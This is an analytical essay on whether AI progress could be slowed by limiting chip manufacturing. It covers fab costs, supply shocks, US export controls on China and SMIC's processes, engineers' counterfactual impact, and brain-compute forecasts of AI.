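Chip making would be easier to regulate than software, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, while anyone with a computer can write a program. Branwen compares these companies' fabs to the knot of a bow tie, because materials, machines and skills from all over the world go into a few plants, and the chips they make go to every industry. A regulator would need to control only the plants, not their suppliers or the chips' users. It could restrict research, fine companies that exceed a limit, or withdraw subsidies. Governments already subsidize some fabs, and New York State reportedly supplied $1 billion for a GlobalFoundries fab that cost more than $4.6 billion.

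Regulated companies might respond by building smaller fabs in countries without the rule. Branwen doubts that this would defeat the regulation, because economies of scale concentrated the industry in the first place. Smaller fabs would make more expensive chips and improve more slowly, which is what the regulator wanted. Branwen relies partly on learning curves, and the wartime production records suggest that experience accounts for only about half of the fall in costs. But the fixed cost of a fab is a strong enough reason on its own to doubt that moving to smaller fabs would defeat the regulation.

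Chips would also be hard to make in secret. One Intel plant has 400,000 square feet of clean rooms, and a large fab can draw around 60 megawatts of power and need 40 miles of pipes for purified water. Illegal drugs come from small laboratories that use century-old chemistry, so the failure of drug laws is weak evidence that limits on chips would fail.

The argument is weaker on the cost of computing, which also depends on chip design and NVIDIA's prices. A limit on fabs would slow gains in transistor density far more reliably than gains in price-performance, which determines when a dangerous computation becomes affordable.

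### Rock's law and the number of chip makers

Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years. The costs Branwen collected, which are not adjusted for inflation, have risen more slowly.

| Year | Reported cost of a leading fab | Cost if it had doubled every four years since 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
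| 2004 | $2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| 2012 | $9.3 billion | $17 billion |
| 2017 (estimate for TSMC's next fab) | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| 2028 (planned, TSMC) | over $32 billion | about $270 billion |

From 1998 to 2028 the cost of a leading fab doubles about every seven years, or every nine after inflation. Rock's law fits well from 2004 to 2017, when the cost rose tenfold, but not before or after. Under the law, a fab should have cost $10 billion in 2003. It cost about $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s, because chip makers had learned to process more wafers on each machine. Branwen thought a leading fab might cost more than $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. At the average rate since 1998, that would happen around 2040.

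Even this slower rise was enough to drive most companies out. About 20 manufacturers made chips at the 130-nanometre node, 14 at 90 nanometres, nine at 45 and five at 22 or 20. Three companies now make chips at or near the leading edge: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. They rely on EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has developed commercially (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). A government that wanted to stop the printing of finer chips could therefore start with ASML. Each machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML depends on some 5,100 suppliers.

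Rising costs might also slow chip progress without government action. Rupp and Selberherr, whose 2011 model Branwen cites, assumed that the world will spend no more than a fixed share of its annual output on one fab. With a ceiling of 0.01 percent, growth in transistor counts would have started to slow in 2015, and with 0.03 percent, around 2025. A $32 billion fab costs roughly 0.03 percent of what the world now produces in a year. Rupp and Selberherr noted that companies could postpone the limit by paying for fabs jointly, so the model gives no firm date. It does suggest that regulators would be restricting an industry already short of customers who can pay for further advances.

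### What accidents did to prices

An interruption can delay progress once, or it can lower the rate of progress afterwards, and the difference is large over a planning horizon. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, a thousandfold improvement takes about 25 years. A single two-year delay would extend that to about 27 years, while a slowdown to doubling every five years would extend it to about 50.

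Branwen's main example is the flooding in Thailand in October 2011, which struck a region with about a quarter of the world's capacity to make hard disks. In March of that year Branwen had bought a 1.5-terabyte disk for $51, about 29 gigabytes per dollar. In August 2012 the best price Branwen found was 20 gigabytes per dollar. Branwen then forecast that capacity per dollar would double every year from this lower level, as Kryder's law was supposed to guarantee.

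| Date | Forecast (gigabytes per dollar) | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 27 | 22 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23 |
| March 2014 | 54 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 |

Most of the miss probably comes from the assumed growth rate, so it is not strong evidence that the floods did lasting damage. Branwen also quotes figures from Backblaze, an online backup company that buys disks in bulk. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by 45 percent between January 2009 and January 2011, so capacity per dollar was doubling every 2.3 years before the floods, not every year as assumed. At that rate, 20 gigabytes per dollar in August 2012 would have become about 36 two years later, close to the actual 33.

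The floods still had a lasting effect on the level of prices. Extrapolating from Branwen's purchase in March 2011 at the Backblaze rate gives about 80 gigabytes per dollar by August 2014. Disks seem to have returned to roughly their old rate of improvement from a worse starting point, without catching up to the earlier trend. Backblaze's costs did not return to their September 2011 low until September 2013. The industry had expected to recover within a year at most, and shipments had recovered by September 2012. A setback of two to three years is a reasonable estimate, though Branwen's prices come from single bargains.

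Costs also fell more slowly in later years. Backblaze's costs dropped by only 26 percent from January 2015 to January 2017, years after the flooded factories had resumed production. Other causes explain this better than the floods do. Mergers had reduced scores of disk makers to three, which weakened the pressure to cut prices. Buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets, and Backblaze wondered whether customers had decided that four terabytes was enough. Mergers also help to explain the slow recovery from the floods, since Seagate and Western Digital were then absorbing large acquisitions. So do the long-term contracts that tied computer makers to their suppliers. Branwen replies that the chip industry also has dominant companies and long contracts, so these complications make the case more relevant to chips. This is a fair warning about fragility, but it doesn't separate the effect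 of the floods from that of the mergers.

An explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Japan in July 1993 presents the same difficulty. The plant made at least 60 percent of the world's supply of a resin used in packaging memory chips. Within four weeks, the average price of DRAM on the open market rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte. Large computer makers with contracts paid less, but their average price still rose from $37 in May to $55. The industry found ample substitutes for the resin within a week, yet the shortage lasted until the end of 1995. According to the memory analyst Jim Handy, a shortage was developing before the explosion, and other factors kept it going. The accident seems to have made a mild shortage severe by causing panic buying, and to have had little effect on companies' ability to make memory.

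Both cases show that a small number of plants can affect world prices for months or years. They are less useful for judging a permanent rule, because companies rebuild after an accident if they expect to sell what they make. A law that investors expected to last would reduce the return on every future fab, so it could slow progress more than a disaster that destroyed several existing fabs.

### Export controls on China

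In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. US allies followed with their own limits. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands also restricted exports of some deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses light of a longer wavelength.

A new US rule tightened the controls in November 2026. Data centres anywhere in the world will need a licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because US officials see a high risk that chips pass through those countries to China. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic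 coercion, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

Export controls on chipmaking tools may tighten next. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would cover more DUV machines and limit the servicing of those already in China. If allies did not adopt matching rules within 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment. Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) that the Dutch government called this "unacceptable between partners".

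### What China can make without EUV

China's most advanced process is N+3, from the chip maker SMIC. Huawei has used it since late 2025 in a phone chip, the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner took the chip apart and found that N+3 matches the density of N6, a process TSMC introduced around 2020 (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026).

SMIC reaches this density by multiplying the lines that its DUV machines print. To form part of the transistor, it prints lines 128 nanometres apart and coats their sides with a thin film. Removing the original lines leaves two strips of film for each one. Repeating the process doubles the number again, which gives a spacing of 32 nanometres, finer than the machine can print directly. Each extra step takes time and adds a chance of error. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC's density comes with a more complex process that is less efficient and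 harder to control.

A single measure can therefore be misleading. The closest wires on N+3 are 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 on the chips Intel now ships from its 18A process, but N+3 trails 18A by 38 percent in transistor density, according to Tom's Hardware. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as leading Android phones did three years earlier. One of Apple's small low-power cores is 20 percent faster than the Kirin's largest core on whole-number arithmetic, and uses one watt rather than 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

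Huawei's history is the clearest sign that restrictions matter. It was one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its 5-nanometre process, until US rules aimed at Huawei cut it off in late 2020. The company did not return to making its own flagship phone chips until 2023, and then it used SMIC's older 7-nanometre class of process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that even N+3 is considerably less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Five years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei still could not get chips as dense as those it used to buy.

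Large AI chips are harder to make than phone chips. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, and the biggest data-centre processors are nearly six times that size. If 70 percent of the small chips worked and defects were independent, only about 13 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work (0.7^(800/140) ≈ 0.13). Real defects cluster, and designers can switch off faulty parts, so the true figure would be higher. But TechInsights judges in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that low yields make N+3 unsuitable for such chips.

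Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited output also holds back Chinese AI chips, and more immediately than any lack of design skill. Chinese designers are moving quickly. Ma Tong (2026) reports in the state-owned *Global Times* article *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that Huawei now expects its next AI processor in early 2027, three quarters ahead of its original schedule.

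### How far behind China is, and how much of the gap the controls caused

When the Kirin 9030 came out, SMIC was about five years behind TSMC in chip density. Export controls can hardly account for all of that lag, because SMIC was behind before they began. It shipped its first 7-nanometre chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC, so the gap has since grown by roughly a year. Without the controls, SMIC might have narrowed the gap, as late starters often do, so they have probably set it back by more than a year.

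The slowdown at the leading edge also means that a five-year lag now leaves a smaller gap in cell size than it used to. Ahmad and Wagner measured the gate spacing on N+3 at 57 nanometres and the cell height at 228 nanometres. Multiplied together, these give a cell area about twice that of today's N2 node, based on imec's figures. Under the classic form of Moore's law, a five-year lag would make the cell nearly six times as large.

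SMIC has kept improving as well. The same two dimensions each shrank by about 9.5 percent between the process it shipped in late 2023 and N+3 two years later, so the area of a cell fell by 18 percent. At that rate, density would double about every seven years, the same pace as imec's roadmap for the leading chip makers. On these rough figures, the gap between China and the leaders is staying about the same.

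China may not be able to keep advancing without EUV machines. Experts interviewed for Stokel-Walker's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (2026) said that SMIC can approach the 5-nanometre class with DUV machines, but that going further is unlikely to be economical. Stacking chips in one package would help. However, Kuo's *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check* (2026) reports that Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's machines, says packaging cannot fully replace EUV. Zeiss has a commercial interest in that view, but SMIC's rising costs support it.

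China is furthest behind in chipmaking machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China's lithography makers are aiming for five DUV machines a year, while ASML makes about 130. China has a prototype EUV machine, but it has not made any chips. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* says the work is where ASML's was in 2004. ASML then took about 15 years to reach volume production. If China takes as long, it will reach volume production around 2041.

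A follower can go faster, since it knows which approach worked and can hire people who have seen it. Low and colleagues start from ASML's history and recommend anchoring any forecast of commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines to the late 2030s. For the best kind of DUV machine, which prints through a film of water, they suggest the mid-2030s. SMIC still depends on imported machines of this kind, so the MATCH Act's limits on servicing could hurt more than another ban on new sales. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, is more optimistic about China's chips than about its machines. Both views can be right as long as the imported machines keep running.

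### Slowing one country and slowing the leading edge

The controls have made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China. They do not limit what TSMC, Samsung or Intel may develop, so they do not delay when someone somewhere can first afford a given computation. A planner worried about what the Chinese government might do gains several years from the controls, but one worried about anyone at all gains very little.

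The controls could slow the leading edge indirectly by taking customers away from the companies that fund research. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. But China's share of ASML's revenue is already falling, from nearly a third in 2025 to an expected 20 percent in 2026, and demand from AI has kept orders for ASML's best machines high. Losing Chinese sales would not necessarily reduce research while other customers are waiting for machines.

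Restrictions also give China a reason to spend more. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its quarterly revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, about 91 percent of it from China, according to Ma Jingjing's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). The AI boom explains part of this growth. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up the development of competing Chinese machines, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). Dassen has an interest in protecting ASML's sales, but a Chinese fab that cannot count on buying ASML's machines does have a strong incentive to help a local supplier improve.

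For now, most of this Chinese research reproduces what ASML and TSMC already know, so it adds little to progress at the leading edge. In the longer run it could undermine Branwen's argument, which depends on a single company or alliance being able to slow chip progress worldwide. If China develops its own EUV machines in the late 2030s, none will be able to. Governments that use their control over ASML against China are therefore weakening a power they would need to impose any worldwide limit.

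### Whether producing countries would agree

A worldwide limit would need the consent of the governments that host the main companies, at least the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Each country earns a great deal from the industry. The Dutch objection to the MATCH Act led to a public dispute, even though the Act involves a much smaller sacrifice, requested by an ally and aimed at a rival.

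Any country that refused to join an agreement to slow chip progress would gain, because it could sell better chips than the members were allowed to make, or use them itself. In 2012, Branwen thought China was very unlikely to take part. Its government relied on economic growth for its authority, its large companies could resist rules that hurt them, and it saw many international agreements as a way for richer countries to deny China what they had already enjoyed. Branwen expected some of this to change by 2040. The export controls have probably made agreement harder, since Chinese officials now have a recent example of chip rules designed to keep their country behind.

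If China refused to join a limit and the allied producers stopped at today's N2 node, the freeze could still hold the leading edge in place for roughly seven to fifteen years before China passed it. SMIC's cells are about twice as large as N2's, so if its density kept doubling every seven years, it would catch up in about seven years. If it cannot get that far without EUV, catching up might take until the late 2030s. The allies' lead would shrink throughout the freeze, and each would be tempted to leave the agreement early.

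Branwen finds some encouragement in the history of nuclear weapons. In 1960 John F. Kennedy expected as many as twenty nuclear powers by 1964, but there were only five, and few countries have joined them since. Chips might seem easier to control, because continuing Moore's law means improving on the best existing technology, while a new nuclear state only has to copy what others have already done. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas had made a similar comparison and proposed a ban, modelled on the controls on nuclear fuel, on producing faster computers, but he later stopped believing that restricting hardware could work.

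The comparison is seriously flawed because the countries in the lead would have to give up the most under a freeze on chips. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let the five countries that already had them keep them, so the strongest states gained by enforcing it. It is a much better precedent for the export controls on China than for a limit on everyone.

The economic cost would be large. If price-performance stopped improving, after ten years buyers would pay about 14 times as much for the same computation as they would have if it had kept improving at its long-run rate of 1.3 times a year. A freeze on new nodes alone would cost less, since better designs and lower margins could still reduce prices. Branwen accepts that any delay to economic growth leads to deaths, that more expensive processors would hurt poor countries, and that only a very solid case could justify a limit,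 but does not try to make that case.

### Speed limits for energy and competition

Governments might more readily accept a limit on chips for reasons unrelated to dangerous technology. *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (Burns, 2024) proposes limiting how many transistors companies may put on a chip. Packing them closely concentrates heat, so data centres need elaborate cooling and ever more power. Burns would replace the pursuit of density with "computational sufficiency", meaning only as much computation as society needs for its problems. This should save energy, reduce costs and let in new companies that the price of fabs has kept out of the market.

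Burns sees the European Union's AI Act as the first step. It requires developers to disclose the estimated energy consumption of their models and asks the European Commission to consider binding measures. The proposal doesn't specify a number for the limit or a way to enforce it. Export rules show, though, that officials can write a legal definition of an advanced chip.

The argument that limiting chip density would save energy is doubtful. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009 and every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, and smaller transistors produced much of that gain. Burns replies that engineers would have found other ways to save energy if they had aimed at it directly. They might have, but the Kirin 9030, made on a less dense process, uses far more power than Apple's chips for the same work. A cap on density would save energy only if people also computed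 less. Limiting the electricity a data centre may use would address the problem more directly, and would encourage the use of efficient chips that a density cap would forbid.

A better argument for the limit is that it could increase competition. If the leading edge stopped advancing, companies that cannot afford a new node every few years would have time to reach it, and more of them could share the market. But it would be hard to win support for the limit in Washington, because the Chinese chip maker SMIC would be among the companies that caught up.

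## What one engineer or one company can change

Engineers who think faster chips are dangerous can stop making them without waiting for a government to act. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that he could imagine a day when he would have to stop his own work. Joy had helped design three microprocessor architectures, SPARC, picoJava and MAJC. How much an engineer like Joy could change by leaving depends on who would do the work instead.

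### Joy's forecast and his proposal

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) explained that until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to last only until about 2010, when chips would start to reach physical limits. The physicist Brosl Hasslacher then told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules or atoms replace printed transistors, had become practical. Joy now expected thirty more years of progress at the old rate or faster. By 2030, he thought, machines would be "a million times as powerful" as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for intelligent robots, something he had previously thought was very far off. He feared that such robots, like engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines, could copy themselves out of control.

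A million-fold gain takes about 20 doublings, so the forecast implies a doubling every 18 months over thirty years. Doubling every two years would give only a 33,000-fold gain.

The million-fold gain Joy predicted has already arrived, but only for the matrix multiplications that AI needs. If a personal computer in 2000 performed about a billion arithmetic operations per second, a machine a million times as powerful performs 10¹⁵. NVIDIA's B200 chip of 2024 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers, even without the 4-bit numbers and sparsity that inflate NVIDIA's own figure. But the chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. If that is twenty times the price of a personal computer, the gain per dollar is about 125,000-fold. Joy was also wrong about the cause, since the gain came from chip makers continuing to print smaller transistors and designers arranging them to suit AI.

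Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research that would be too dangerous in anyone's hands. His model was the unilateral US decision to abandon biological weapons. The US gave them up because terrorists or hostile states could easily have copied them. Joy thought inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories as well as military ones. He also thought scientists and engineers would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report violations even if they suffered badly for it.

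Joy applied a similar standard to himself, though he felt responsible only for work he might still do. At the time, he was trying to make software more reliable, which he believed made the world safer. He wrote that he "would be morally obligated to stop this work" if he came to believe the opposite.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that refusals by individual scientists seemed a weak response to a threat as large as the one Joy described. They accused him of tunnel vision because he extended a technical trend into the future and left out the governments, courts, companies and protesters that change a technology's course. In 1974, for example, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running by then. Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable until consumers and regulators turned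 against them. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing one modified corn, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn contaminated other harvests.

Brown and Duguid also reassured readers that computer scientists were almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old. That reassurance is out of date, because AI systems now converse fluently. The pair's point about institutions does not depend on that claim, and it leaves individuals a role. They noted that a warning can prevent what it predicts if enough people act on it. Publishing his essay may therefore have given Joy more influence than resigning from Sun would have.

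### Who would do the work instead

The counterfactual effect of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, someone slightly less efficient would have saved nine, so by taking it she saves one extra life a week. Likewise, an engineer at a petrochemical company adds to the world's carbon emissions only if she causes more of them than the next applicant would have.

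Comparing an engineer only with their direct replacement is too simple, because the replacement usually leaves another job. Todd (2012) calls this the iteration effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*. If a lithography engineer resigns and someone from another chip company fills the post, that company then has a vacancy, and filling it may open another. Chip research has one fewer worker only if the chain ends in a post that stays empty. If someone from another field fills the last post, chip research loses only the difference in skill.

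The careers organisation 80,000 Hours promoted the replaceability argument in its early days, and later apologised for sometimes making it look too simple. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it pointed out that employers often cannot fill a skilled post at the same salary, and that the best candidate may be much better than the second best. If a worker appears to do great harm, the true harm is still great even if it is only half as large as it appears.

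### One researcher in 100,000

Suppose that 100,000 equally productive researchers improve chips, that the pace of improvement is proportional to their number, and that one of them leaves and is not replaced. Over ten years the field loses ten researcher-years of work. The others make up that work in about a ten-thousandth of a year, so the chips expected after ten years arrive about 53 minutes late.

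More generally, if the people who leave provided a share s of all the effort, progress that would have taken T years is late by

delay = T × s / (1 − s)

| What the field of 100,000 loses | Delay to ten years of progress |
|---|---|
| One average researcher, whose replacement is 90 percent as productive | 5 minutes |
| One average researcher, with no replacement | 53 minutes |
| One researcher as productive as 100 others | 3.7 days |
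| One researcher as productive as 1,000 others | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 average researchers | 13 months |

The delay would be short under other assumptions too. In a field of only 10,000 researchers, one departure would delay progress by less than nine hours. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, as in one version of Bloom's model, the delay falls from 53 minutes to about 40.

But even a 53-minute delay adds up when it affects every buyer of computing. If price-performance improves by 30 percent a year, the delay makes computing 0.0026 percent more expensive, or about $5 million a year on the $196 billion that buyers paid for AI chips in 2025. If the replacement is 90 percent as productive, the figure falls to about $500,000.

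### Specialists, inventors and executives

Some researchers are more productive than others, but the table shows that exceptional talent alone has little effect on the pace of progress. Even someone who did the work of a thousand colleagues could delay a decade of progress by only five weeks.

A specialist matters more when everyone else is waiting for the part they work on. Suppose only twenty people in the world can develop a component, the job takes them two years, and one leaves. The other nineteen need more than five extra weeks, which delays the whole node by that much if theirs is the last part to be ready, but not at all if another part is later still. Employers also have a strong reason to train more people for any job that so few can do.

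An inventor speeds up progress by the time it would have taken someone else to have the same idea. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild came up with the integrated circuit within about half a year of each other, in 1958 and 1959. If either had chosen another career, the delay would probably have been months rather than years. Other inventions may have had no second inventor close behind, and the historical record rarely shows how long they would have been delayed. Joy thought that the big advances in information technology came from physical scientists, not from computer architects like himself. If he was right, his resignation would have slowed chip progress less than the loss of a physicist with a new idea.

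Executives have more influence than their own work would give them because they direct the work of others. Mody argued in IEEE Spectrum that even executives are largely locked into the industry's schedule, but they still choose which research to fund and how ambitious each project is. If an executive puts 5,000 of the 100,000 researchers on a project that produces nothing for three years, the field loses 15,000 researcher-years, or about eight weeks of progress.

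### Intel's late node

Intel's leaders aimed to make the 10-nanometre node 2.7 times as dense as the previous one, and after years of delays the company admitted that the goal had been too aggressive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Now Content To 'Match' TSMC's Process Technology*. If density doubled every two years, an increase that large would take 2.9 years. Bob Swan, then chief executive, said Intel had set "a more and more aggressive goal" just as progress was getting harder, as IPS News' *Arm Macs and AMD rising* reports. Processors made on the new node reached laptops in August 2019, three years late and with lower clock speeds than before.

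Intel lowered its density target for the next node to a twofold increase, but that node was late too. Android Authority reported that Intel had found a defect in the process and postponed some server chips by a year, to 2023.

Intel's delay set back the industry's most advanced chips less than it set back Intel. TSMC was making 7-nanometre chips by about 2018, and Intel's rival AMD was selling desktop processors made on that process by mid-2019. Engineers usually treat TSMC's 7-nanometre process as comparable to Intel's 10-nanometre one. If Intel had kept to its schedule, chips of this density would have gone on sale in about 2016, so they arrived at most two years late. The true loss was probably smaller, because a target so far ahead of the trend may not have been achievable in 2016. If Intel had aimed to double density instead, it might have been on time, and buyers would have had somewhat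 denser chips for a year or two.

The setback also did not delay the nodes that followed. *Intel's 10nm Node* (Shilov, 2020) reports that by mid-2020 TSMC and Samsung were working on nodes labelled 7, 6 and 5 nanometres and smaller. Apple announced that year that it would stop using Intel's processors in its Macs. When customers switch to a rival, their money helps pay for the rival's next node. Intel also helped its competitors by funding some of ASML's research on EUV in 2012, because Samsung and TSMC used EUV machines before Intel did.

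Customers who stayed with Intel were worse off. The delay held back new processor designs, which Intel had tied to the new node, and strained the supply of 14-nanometre chips, according to PC Gamer's *What's been going wrong for Intel?*. It barely affected buyers of AI chips, since TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones.

### A company with no rival

No company could have stepped in for ASML as TSMC did for Intel. To make light, an ASML EUV machine drops 50,000 beads of molten tin a second and hits each one twice with a laser. The mirrors that focus the light are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be no more than a millimetre, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*.

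If ASML had given up on EUV in 2012, chip makers would have lost little until about 2020, as SMIC's progress without it shows. Further gains would then have become much more expensive, and a newcomer would have needed many years to develop the machines, as China does today. Chip density might then have fallen a decade or more behind its actual path, though designers could still have raised price-performance in other ways.

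ASML's managers have limited freedom to hold back a better machine, because an individual manager is fairly easy to replace, even though the organisation is not. If they did hold one back, no competitor could supply one, and chip makers would suffer nearly the whole delay. But shareholders would soon look for new managers. If the company went bankrupt, a buyer could take over its factories and hire its engineers.

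### Whether a small or replaceable contribution can be wrong

Even if faster chips do more harm than good, anyone who works on them seems to have an excuse, because someone else would otherwise do the job. MacAskill goes further and argues that taking such a job can be better than refusing it. If a petrochemical engineer causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, and gives much of her salary to charity, some people are better off and nobody is worse off. MacAskill compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

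One objection draws on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job making them, and someone more enthusiastic will take it if he refuses. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill accepts this for George but thinks many young people have no such commitment against the careers open to them. 80,000 Hours adds that most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid harming someone who is about to suffer the same harm anyway, such as shooting a person whom a hitman is about to shoot.

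A reply to MacAskill from the Oxford Uehiro Centre considers whole industries, citing a Wall Street veteran who believed that people in mortgage securitisation would collectively have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the harm they had caused. This shows that donations cannot always make up for an industry's harm, but not how much of that harm any one replaceable member could have prevented.

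The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a different excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, they leave the victims in agony. Parfit at first gave two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. One was that each belongs to a group that together causes great suffering, and the other was that each adds a tiny but real amount of pain to many people, which adds up to a lot.

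In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) gave up the first explanation. He had once thought it a mistake to ignore what people do together, but now wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought the effects of each act were enough, however thinly spread, and suggested imagining that the whole effect fell on one person. On this approach, an engineer in the example above should take the 53 minutes as seriously as a cost or benefit of $5 million a year to a single buyer.

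This is a good answer to engineers who think their work is too small to matter, but not to those who expect someone else to do it equally well. Parfit's example of wounded men in a desert shows why. If a helper adds a pint of water to a cart with room in it, every man gets slightly more to drink. If the cart is already full, the pint overflows, and the helper had no reason to add it. An engineer with a perfect replacement is like the helper at the full cart. On Parfit's later view, the effects of her work give her no reason to leave. On his earlier view, she could still be acting wrongly as one of a group that together does harm.

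Few replacements are perfect, and some jobs stay unfilled, so most engineers are somewhere between the two helpers. For them, Parfit's later view and MacAskill's argument are more similar than they seem. In both, the difference that one person's act makes counts, and they differ mostly on how likely a replacement is and how good the replacement would be.

### Leaving together and working on governance

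Many engineers acting together could have a large effect. If 10,000 of the 100,000 researchers left for good, ten years of progress would take 13 months longer. If half of them left, it would take 20 years. The actual delays would be shorter because employers would raise salaries and train newcomers.

Parfit's analysis also suggests why this rarely happens. If leaving cost nothing, each engineer who wanted slower progress should leave as long as there was any chance that enough others would. But engineers who leave lose their salaries, and a few who left alone would achieve very little, so each needs to know what the others will do. A professional body could reduce the risk of leaving alone by organising a pledge that takes effect only once a certain number have signed. A walkout at a single chip maker would mostly send its customers to rivals, as Intel's delay did. ASML's engineers would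 have far more power because the company's customers have no other supplier.

80,000 Hours' career review of AI hardware, first written in 2023, encourages hardware experts to use their skills in AI governance, for example by forecasting the cost of computing or designing ways to monitor how AI companies use chips. It does not ask them to leave the industry, though it warns that work there could make chips cheaper and so speed up AI. It recommends jobs at companies such as NVIDIA to people who need experience, but notes that the pay may make it hard to leave. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* calls it "a hard question" whether people who want to reduce the risks of AI should take jobs that also advance it.

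The size of each field supports the advice, at least for those who do move on. By the arithmetic above, five years of average work in the chip industry would bring progress forward by about 26 minutes, even if nobody else would have taken the job. In mid-2023 the review counted only about 13 to 32 people focused on existential risk who worked full time on forecasting and governing AI hardware, so one more would have enlarged that group by 3 to 8 percent.

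## How the hardware trend enters forecasts of AI

The oldest way to forecast human-level AI is to estimate how much computing power the brain has, then extend Moore's law to the year when a computer will have as much. Joy's forecast for 2030 relied on similar reasoning. Newer forecasts treat better chips as one of three sources of growth, along with higher spending and better algorithms. If chip progress slowed, the length of the delay to AI would therefore depend on whether the other two continued, and forecasters disagree about that.

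### Matching the brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Moravec, who built robots, knew that vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

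Moravec checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak, because he had no separate evidence for the fraction.

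Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second within about a decade, but he doubted anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when the hardware cost about $1,000, and he extrapolated from his trend that this would happen in the 2020s.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from single neurons. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, so the lower bound was about six doublings away and the upper bound about sixteen. He assumed a doubling every 12 to 18 months.

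| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ operations per second on the best supercomputer (Bostrom) | 2004–2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ on the best supercomputer (Bostrom) | 2015–2024 | By 2024, forty of NVIDIA's B200 chips were enough |
| 10¹⁴ for $1,000 (Moravec) | 2020s | $1,000 buys about 6 × 10¹³, if a B200 costs $40,000 |

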